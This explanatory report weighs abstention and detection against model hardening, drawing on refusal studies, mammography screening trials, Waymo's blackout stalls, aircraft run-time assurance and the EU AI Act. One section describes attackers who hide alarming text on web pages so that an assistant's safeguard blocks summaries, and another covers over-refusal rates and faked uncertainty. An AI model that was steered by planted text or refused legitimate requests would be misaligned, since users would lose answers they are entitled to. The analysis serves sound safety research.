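Because the safety and helpfulness scores are multiplied, a dangerous answer scores zero even if it is helpful, and a safe but bare refusal scores low. An answer can also count as helpful if it clearly explains a refusal or offers a useful alternative.

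Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, to isolate its effect. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, two models that differ in many other ways. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's rules, compared answers to 2,000 requests on topics related to illegal activity.

| Comparison | Training | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
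| Same model | Refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Same model | Safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusals | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | Safe completions | 90% | 56% |

The remaining mistakes also tended to be less serious. On requests related to biological risks, an automated grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. In the comparison of two versions of the same model, the new training made answers to these requests more helpful and left safety about the same.

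The requests came from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, so the results don't show how well the method works against attackers who adapt to it. An attacker might, for instance, ask for many permitted overviews and combine them. The method also depends on correctly judging which details are dangerous. This is hardest in fields such as virology, where the useful and dangerous details may be the same.

Safe completions are still an advantage of hardening. A detector can pass or block a request, or send it to another model, but only a model that writes the answer can leave out the dangerous part. If a partial answer is half as useful to a harmless user as a full one, mistakenly giving a partial answer deprives that user of half as much as refusing outright. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on this approach, and proposes keeping the refusal but adding an explanation and a constructive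 alternative.

### False alarms as a weapon

*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) shows that attackers can exploit a safeguard's false alarms to block other people's legitimate requests, by using specially written prompts or tampering with training data.

Attackers can easily trigger refusals in systems that read outside material. Anthropic notes that its classifiers check everything Fable reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can cause a block. A company might try to stop AI assistants from summarising criticism of its products by hiding alarming text on the pages where the criticism appears. The detector would then block the summary, even though it was working as designed.

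Attackers can also overload the people who act as the fallback. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which attackers tampered with training data so that a classifier abstained on many inputs, leaving people to handle them. If a hospital's radiologists can read 100 returned films a day and an attacker makes the classifier return 1,000, the radiologists can't keep up, even though the classifier has given no wrong diagnosis.

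A hardened model defends better against this kind of attack when it can ignore the hostile text and finish the task. A model trained to refuse whenever it sees something suspicious would have the same weakness, because hostile text could still stop it from finishing.

### Who goes without an answer

Abstention can raise a system's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy for a particular group. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues studied classifiers that look for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, many of whom may be undiagnosed and most need a correct reading.

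In a hypothetical example, a hospital has 1,000 films, of which 100 show fluid but no tube. The classifier abstains whenever its confidence falls below a threshold the hospital sets.

| Films | Right, confident | Right, unsure | Wrong, confident | Wrong, unsure | Accuracy, answering all | Accuracy, abstaining if unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid, no tube | 20 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 60% | 40% |
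| Others | 800 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 92% | 98% |
| All | 820 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 89% | 94% |

The classifier has learned that no tube means no fluid, so it is wrong with high confidence about many patients without a tube. Its correct answers for these patients often have low confidence. Abstention therefore removes more correct answers than errors for this group, while the overall accuracy the hospital sees rises from 89% to 94%.

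Jones and colleagues found that abstaining affected groups unequally in all five datasets they tested. On a task of identifying hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy for the worst-off group fell as the classifier abstained more. On chest X-rays, the worst-off group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On a language task, every group improved, but when the classifier answered only half of the questions, the worst-off group's accuracy had risen from 65% to 75% and the next group's from 77% to 95%.

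The remedy that worked was to train the classifiers to be about equally accurate for every group before letting them abstain. Abstention then improved accuracy for all groups. This training requires knowing which group each example belongs to, which developers often don't. The result is also evidence that abstention works best on top of a good model and cannot make up for bias.

Refusal rates can also vary by language. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages, with 400 questions per language. GPT-4o refused none in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu, which is only eight refusals. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall. GPT-4o's gap between languages is small, but an average across languages would have hidden it.

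### Uncertainty as a pretext

An operator can also pretend that its model is uncertain. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants but would attract regulators' attention by rejecting them. Instead, it trains its model to report low confidence for these applicants and sends them to a long manual review. Many give up, and the lender's records make the discrimination look like caution.

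The researchers showed that this is easy to do. For applicants in the targeted group, training pushes the model's probabilities towards these values, where C is the number of possible labels and ε is a number between 0 and 1 that the lender chooses:

correct label: ε + (1 − ε)/C

each other label: (1 − ε)/C

With two labels, "will repay" and "will default", and ε = 0.2, the model assigns a probability of 60% to the correct label and 40% to the other. The correct label still has the higher probability, so an auditor who checks only accuracy finds nothing wrong. But if the lender abstains below 90% confidence, nobody in the group gets a decision.

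Rabanser and colleagues propose that an auditor detect this pretence by comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy on a set of test cases. Answers given with 60% confidence should be right about 60% of the time, but the lender's may be right 95% of the time. The lender would use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, to show that the answers came from its real model without revealing how the model works.

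The audit works only if the test cases include enough people like those the lender is targeting. It also can't distinguish deliberate underconfidence from poor training, although a regulator may want the lender to correct either.

No comparable audit exists for a refusal based on a policy, because the model doesn't have to claim to be uncertain. Some critics of Fable 5's hidden safeguard suspected a commercial motive, since it restricted outsiders' work on advanced AI while Anthropic could keep using its best model for the same purpose. Publishing the policy and notifying users when it applies at least lets outsiders judge whether the stated danger justifies it.

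### Figures that would allow a fair comparison

Companies publish figures that are hard to compare. Anthropic reported an 85% reduction in biology fallbacks without giving the number before or after. It also reported that a new classifier blocked one technique in over 99% of cases, but did not say how many more programmers the classifier interrupted. OpenAI's automated helpfulness scores left out answers that its grader had judged unsafe, while its human comparisons included them.

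For each version of a system, a developer could publish the share of ordinary requests it declines and how often adaptive attackers succeed against it at the same settings. Either figure alone can mislead, because a system can avoid false alarms by answering everything or stop attacks by refusing everything. Classifier blocks and the model's own refusals need separate counts. Fields such as chemistry and security also need their own rates, because a low overall average can hide a very high rate in one field.

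Only the operator can measure a low false-alarm rate accurately, because the measurement takes many harmless requests that are typical of what people really send. At a rate of 0.05%, it takes about 200,000 of them to observe 100 false alarms. Harmful requests are too rare to measure the success rate of attacks in the same way. If 1 in 100,000 requests is harmful, an operator would have to examine 10 million to find 100, so it has to pay people to attack the system instead.

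People should also review a random sample of flagged requests and report how many were really harmful. Counting refusals automatically is unreliable. Jordan found that a common shortcut, searching for phrases that typically open a refusal, put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while the judges put it at 20.9%. For Opus 5, the shortcut gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%.

With results at several levels of strictness, a developer could calculate how many more harmless requests it refuses for each additional attack it stops, as in the example of 124,000 false alarms. It could then compare tightening the detector with training the model further. If training stops the same attacks with fewer refusals of harmless requests, the developer should harden the model first.

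## Is there a safe alternative to answering?

Whether it is safe to decline an input depends on what happens next. If software declines to judge a scan, a radiologist can read it, and the patient can usually wait a day for the result. But a car that declines to cross a junction is still in the road, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. In high-stakes uses, detection is therefore safer than hardening the model only if a good fallback is ready and can handle all the inputs the detector sends it.

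### What each design costs

Builders can extend Chow's rule, which weighs an error against an abstention on a single input, to a whole system. Let p be the share of inputs that are unusual, whether unfamiliar or adversarial, t the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false-alarm rate. An error costs E and an abstention costs A. If the model gets every unusual input wrong that the detector misses, detection costs this much per input on average:

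p × [(1 − t) × E + t × A] + (1 − p) × f × A

A hardened model answers everything. If it still gets a share r of the unusual inputs wrong, and hardening adds errors on a share g of the ordinary ones, the average cost is

p × r × E + (1 − p) × g × E

Neither formula counts the errors that the original model already makes on ordinary inputs.

Suppose 1% of inputs are unusual, and the detector catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of ordinary inputs. The hardened model gets 40% of the unusual inputs wrong and makes 1% more errors on ordinary ones. Each error counts as a loss of 1,000. In the last row, attackers raise the share of unusual inputs to 5% and adapt, so the detector catches only 10% of them. All these numbers are illustrative.

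| Situation | Cost of an abstention | Detection | Hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap fallback | 1 | 2.06 | 13.9 |
| Break-even | about 207 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Expensive fallback | 300 | 19.3 | 13.9 |
| Cheap fallback, adaptive attackers | 1 | 45.05 | 29.5 |

In the first row, added errors on ordinary inputs account for 9.9 of hardening's total loss of 13.9. Without those errors, hardening's loss would be 4, and detection would have a higher loss if each abstention counted as a loss of more than about 35.

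A builder could also put the detector in front of the hardened model. If the two fail independently, the combined system has a loss of about 10.3 with a low-loss fallback and no attackers. This is worse than detection alone because the hardened model still makes its extra errors on ordinary inputs. Under attack, the loss is about 27.1, slightly less than with hardening alone.

The formulas treat A as fixed, but the loss from each abstention often rises with the number of abstentions, for example when returned films overwhelm a hospital's radiologists.

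### Mammograms

Breast screening is well suited to a model that detects unusual inputs and abstains. A missed cancer does far more harm than an extra reading, and in much of Europe two radiologists already read every mammogram, so they can handle those on which the model abstains.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham et al., 2023) describes CoDoC, an early system for deciding when a diagnostic AI should defer to a clinician. CoDoC learned from past cases at which scores the AI had been more reliable than clinicians. It let the AI decide cases with those scores and sent the rest to a clinician. On past British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading without missing more cancers, and it cut clinicians' workload by 66%.

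AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a simpler rule that Verboom and colleagues tested in 2025. The AI decided whether to recall a woman for more tests only when it was confident, and two radiologists read the other scans. The researchers applied the rule to 41,469 Dutch mammograms from 2003 to 2018. These included 332 cancers found at screening and 34 "interval" cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a normal result and before the next screening.

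The best measure of confidence was the entropy of the AI's estimated probability that the most suspicious region was malignant. Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when that probability is 50%, and falls to about 0.14 bits when it is 2%. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Mammography*, the rule reduced the radiologists' workload by 38% without changing the rates of recall or cancer detection. The article shows scans of two invasive cancers that the AI would have missed on its own. The AI was uncertain about both, so the rule would have sent them to radiologists.

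The 38% is a share of scans, and the share of reading time saved may be smaller. If uncertain scans take twice as long to read as confident ones, removing the confident 38% saves only 23% of the reading time. Verboom told RSNA, the North American radiology society, that a prospective trial should measure the time saved, and that sending women home without a radiologist seeing their scans was still some way off.

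The strongest trial evidence comes from a more cautious design, in which the AI decided how many radiologists read each mammogram but never cleared one alone. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

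HealthDay (2026) reports a trial of 105,934 women with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 with the AI and 1.76 without it. The difference, about 82 cases against 93, could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that the AI did not make screening much worse. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% less reading work. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, according to epocrates, a medical reference service.

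*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, a Norwegian study, suggests how many cancers would be missed if no radiologist read the low-risk scans. The 70% of scans that the AI scored lowest contained 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found, or about one cancer in every 6,700 of these scans. They also contained 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers, but the radiologists had not caught those at screening either. For 12 of the 107, both radiologists had scored the scan above 2 on a five-point scale of suspicion, so a few of the cancers that the AI would have missed had looked suspicious to both of them.

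The operator largely chooses how much work is left for radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review from September 2026, describes the workload saving as a setting rather than a property of the technology. It found that recalls fell by about 20% in a Danish programme and rose by 13% in a Spanish one, and attributes such differences to the threshold and to how clinics settle disagreements.

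A clinic takes a risk if it cuts its staff to match the reduced workload. Suppose it keeps only enough radiologists to read 62% of its scans, then buys a new scanner, and the AI is uncertain about 95% of the new scans. The radiologists then have about 53% more scans to read until someone adapts the AI to the new scanner.

The software can also mislead the radiologists who act as the fallback. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%. A system that hands over an uncertain scan should therefore probably hide its suggestion until the radiologist has recorded an opinion. The cost formula assumes that handing over scans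 reduces false negatives, and that reduction depends on the radiologists judging independently.

### Driverless cars

When a driverless car cannot or should not continue a trip, it is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition". The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The right condition depends on the circumstances. In the examples from *Minimal risk condition*, by the British standards body BSI, a car with a minor sensor fault pulls over to a motorway's hard shoulder, and a slow shuttle with a damaged front sensor stops at once.

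It is less clear whether stopping in a traffic lane counts as a safe alternative. A 2022 analysis from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society distinguishes the best condition that a car's software can reach from the best that working software could reach in the same vehicle on the same road. Without this distinction, any stop would qualify. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both are a stop in the lane. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the software may only be able to stop in the lane, but working software would have reached the shoulder. The analysis counts the second stop as a failure, even if it was the safest option left.

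The definition also considers only the risk of a crash. A car that stands still in front of an ambulance may satisfy it.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited at the junctions.

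Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or first responders had to move the car in the rest. Some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company had at first declined to give such figures, citing trade secrets.

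The city's account, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), covers the effects on everyone else. It lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. The table combines the two accounts.

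| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Signals fail, and the cars cross them without notable problems |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a building fire; a Waymo car blocks one of the later crews |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
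| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of incidents |

The 96% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a car that was stopped for 40 minutes before driving on counts the same as one that was stopped for two. SFMTA had no access to the durations or locations of the stops, and asked the regulator to make them public.

Even a small shortage of staff can cause such a backlog. Suppose a remote team can answer 20 requests a minute and usually gets 10, so each car gets an answer almost at once. If a power cut raises demand to 25 requests a minute, the backlog grows by five cars a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait seven and a half minutes. In the cost formula, A rises with p because one event makes the input unusual for every car in the area.

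Part of Waymo's remedy was to have its cars abstain less often. The company says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it had few cars. It now sends the cars information about local power outages so that they cross dark signals with fewer requests, and an alert warns staff when requests rise suddenly. The outage information helps the cars handle the unusual input themselves, which is closer to hardening than to detection.

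Regulators have concentrated on the fallback. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules in April that require companies to respond to first responders within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's order.

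In autumn 2026, Waymo's cars had the opposite problem and drove on when they should have stopped. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 incidents involving closed motorway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. A second recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police gave hand signals, and Waymo had no remedy for that yet. Each recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. The cars' detectors had presumably not flagged these scenes as reasons to stop, so a better fallback would not have helped.

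KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that the DMV ordered Waymo's cars off California's freeways in November. Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, notes that it had allowed them in five of its 13 areas. Avoiding freeways is also a way of abstaining, and it has much milder consequences than stopping in a live lane, because the car never enters the freeway and the passenger only has a slower trip. Developers can therefore make detection safer by moving the decision earlier when they can foresee the conditions that cause trouble.

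### Aircraft

An aircraft needs a fallback that keeps it flying. One solution is run-time assurance, in which a complex controller, which may include a neural network, normally flies the aircraft while a monitor watches it. The monitor hands control to a simpler, verified controller before the aircraft gets into a state from which the simpler one could not save it. Sha described the general idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), and the standards body ASTM has published a standard practice for using run-time assurance in aircraft.

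The switching rule depends on a set of recoverable states, R. A state is in R if the backup controller can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely from there. At each step, the monitor computes every state that the complex controller's proposed command could lead to, allowing for wind and sensor error. If all of them are in R, the monitor allows the command. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

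The proof of safety starts with the aircraft in R. The monitor allows only commands that keep the aircraft in R, and the backup's commands also keep it there, by the definition of R. The aircraft therefore never leaves R, whatever commands the complex controller outputs.

In a hypothetical example, an aircraft is descending at 50 metres a second. The backup takes half a second to respond, then slows the descent by 20 metres a second every second, and must keep the aircraft at least 30 metres above the ground. The monitor checks every tenth of a second. Between checks, the complex controller could at worst speed up the descent to 51 metres a second and lose about 5 metres of height. The aircraft would then lose another 25.5 metres before the backup responded and 65 metres while it pulled up. With the 30-metre margin, the total is about 126 metres, so the monitor leaves the complex controller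 in charge at 130 metres and switches to the backup at 125.

This monitor checks only height, speed and the ground below, so it doesn't need to determine whether an input is unusual. An attacker who alters a runway marking to make a neural network misjudge the approach would also have to deceive the instruments that measure those to get past the monitor. Detecting a dangerous result is easier here than detecting an attack, because engineers can state the danger as an equation.

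The US Air Force has used a system of this type on its F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. It has saved more than ten pilots. The system continually predicts the path of an automatic pull-up, compares that path with a map of the terrain, and takes over at the last moment if the pilot does not act. Taking over late matters because pilots would turn off a system that kept interrupting them.

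The guarantee covers only the dangers that engineers have written down, and only if their model of the aircraft is right. A ground-collision monitor won't stop an aircraft from flying to the wrong destination. Run-time assurance also requires a simple controller that can always reach safety. Engineers can build one for pulling up from a dive, but nobody has a simple, verified program that can drive through San Francisco without working traffic lights.

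### Learning when to stop

When nobody can calculate which states are recoverable, a system might learn when to stop. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) ext ​ends Rejectron, the algorithm that rejects inputs on which equally good rules disagree, from single answers to sequences of actions. The learner has recordings of an expert's actions in familiar conditions. For the new conditions, it has recordings of only the situations the expert went through, not the expert's actions.

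The learner picks a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that matches every familiar recording. It then picks a small group of other policies, called validators, that also match them all. The system follows the first policy until any validator would act differently, then stops. For example, one policy may always brake 30 metres before a bend, while another brakes earlier when the road shines. They brake at the same point on every dry road in the recordings but disagree on an icy road. The car stops there because the recordings do not show what the expert would do.

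If the expert's actions are predictable, and the expert's policy is among the candidates, the researchers proved a limit on two quantities. One is how often the system stops in familiar conditions. The other is how much worse than the expert it does before it stops in the new ones, as a share of the greatest possible loss. With n recordings of each kind and N candidate policies, both are at most

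6 × √( 6k × log N / n )

where k is 7 for 95% confidence. The limit does not grow with the number of steps in a task, as long as the greatest possible loss does not. It is still loose. With a million candidate policies, a limit of 5% takes about 8.4 million recordings of each kind.

Some policies choose actions at random, so a single disagreement between two of them means little. For such policies, the system adds up the differences at each step and stops when the total passes a set limit. The difference at a step is 1 minus the sum, over all actions, of √(first policy's probability × second policy's probability). If one policy turns left 50% of the time and the other 80% of the time, and both otherwise turn right, the difference is about 0.051. With a limit of 0.2, the system stops at the fourth such step.

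Goel and colleagues tested an approximate version on five simulated tasks, with 30 recordings from familiar conditions and an expert who took over when the system stopped. The table shows how much the handover improved performance, as a share of the gap between a system that never stops and the expert working alone.

| Task | Change in conditions | Gap closed | Stops in familiar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
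| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker | Motors at 40% strength | 51% | 1.6% |

In four of the tasks, simpler rules, such as stopping when enough policies in a group disagreed, worked about as well. Stopping was sometimes useless or harmful. When the researchers gave the walker a single shove, the later situations looked familiar and the handover didn't help. In one version of Space Invaders, the expert took over so late that the result was worse than if the system had never stopped.

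The theory assumes that an expert can take over at any moment and without penalty. It also sets no limit on how often the system stops in the new conditions, and Goel and colleagues warn that a large change may make it stop nearly every time. Both assumptions failed during San Francisco's power cut, when many cars needed help at once and the helpers were busy. The method is more promising for a single robot with an operator beside it than for a fleet.

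### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act calls for both designs in high-risk systems. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. It also calls for measures, where appropriate, to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, including inputs made to cause a mistake. A builder who only hardened the model, or only added a detector, would have to explain why the other was not appropriate.

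Under the same article, builders may achieve robustness through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that people be able to halt a system "in a safe state", where this is appropriate and proportionate. The Act does not define a safe state for a given product, leaving that to technical standards and the builder.

In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, because the Act leaves those to separate EU laws on vehicles and aviation.

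### Field data that would settle the choice

For mammography, a trial could randomly assign clinics to the confident-AI rule or to the Swedish design. Researchers would count interval cancers among the women the AI cleared alone, and record radiologists' hours rather than the number of scans. The trial would have to be large because, at the Norwegian rate of one missed cancer in about 6,700 low-risk scans, observing 100 misses would take about 670,000 such scans.

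The clinics could also compare detection with hardening by running a second version of the AI, trained on scans from more scanners, without acting on its results. If it was confident about many more scans and missed no more cancers than the current version, the clinics should switch to it and refer fewer scans. The daily number of referrals matters too, because an average would hide a week in which a new scanner led to more referrals than the readers could handle.

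For driverless cars, the most useful records are the requests for confirmation. The company could log what the car would have done alone and whether the remote worker agreed. Suppose the workers stop one crossing in 1,000, and one in 100 of those would have ended in a crash. The requests then prevent one crash per 100,000. That is worthwhile if most waits last a few seconds, but it may not be if they last ten minutes and block ambulances. Waymo must already have much of this information, and it would need to report power cuts and similar events separately from ordinary days.

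California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* will give regulators some of the data they need. It requires companies applying for a first permit to deploy fully driverless cars to summarise every case in the past year in which a car became immobilised. Reports of cars that should have stopped and did not are just as important, because a company can reduce its immobilisations by making its cars less cautious.

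For aircraft, engineers could use a simulator to replay every switch to the backup controller and check whether the complex controller would have recovered unaided. They would also search flight records for close calls in which the monitor did not switch. If nearly all switches were unnecessary, and a hardened controller removed most of them without adding close calls, hardening would be worthwhile even with the monitor in place. A single close call outside the monitor's list of dangers would be a reason to extend that list before giving the complex controller more freedom.
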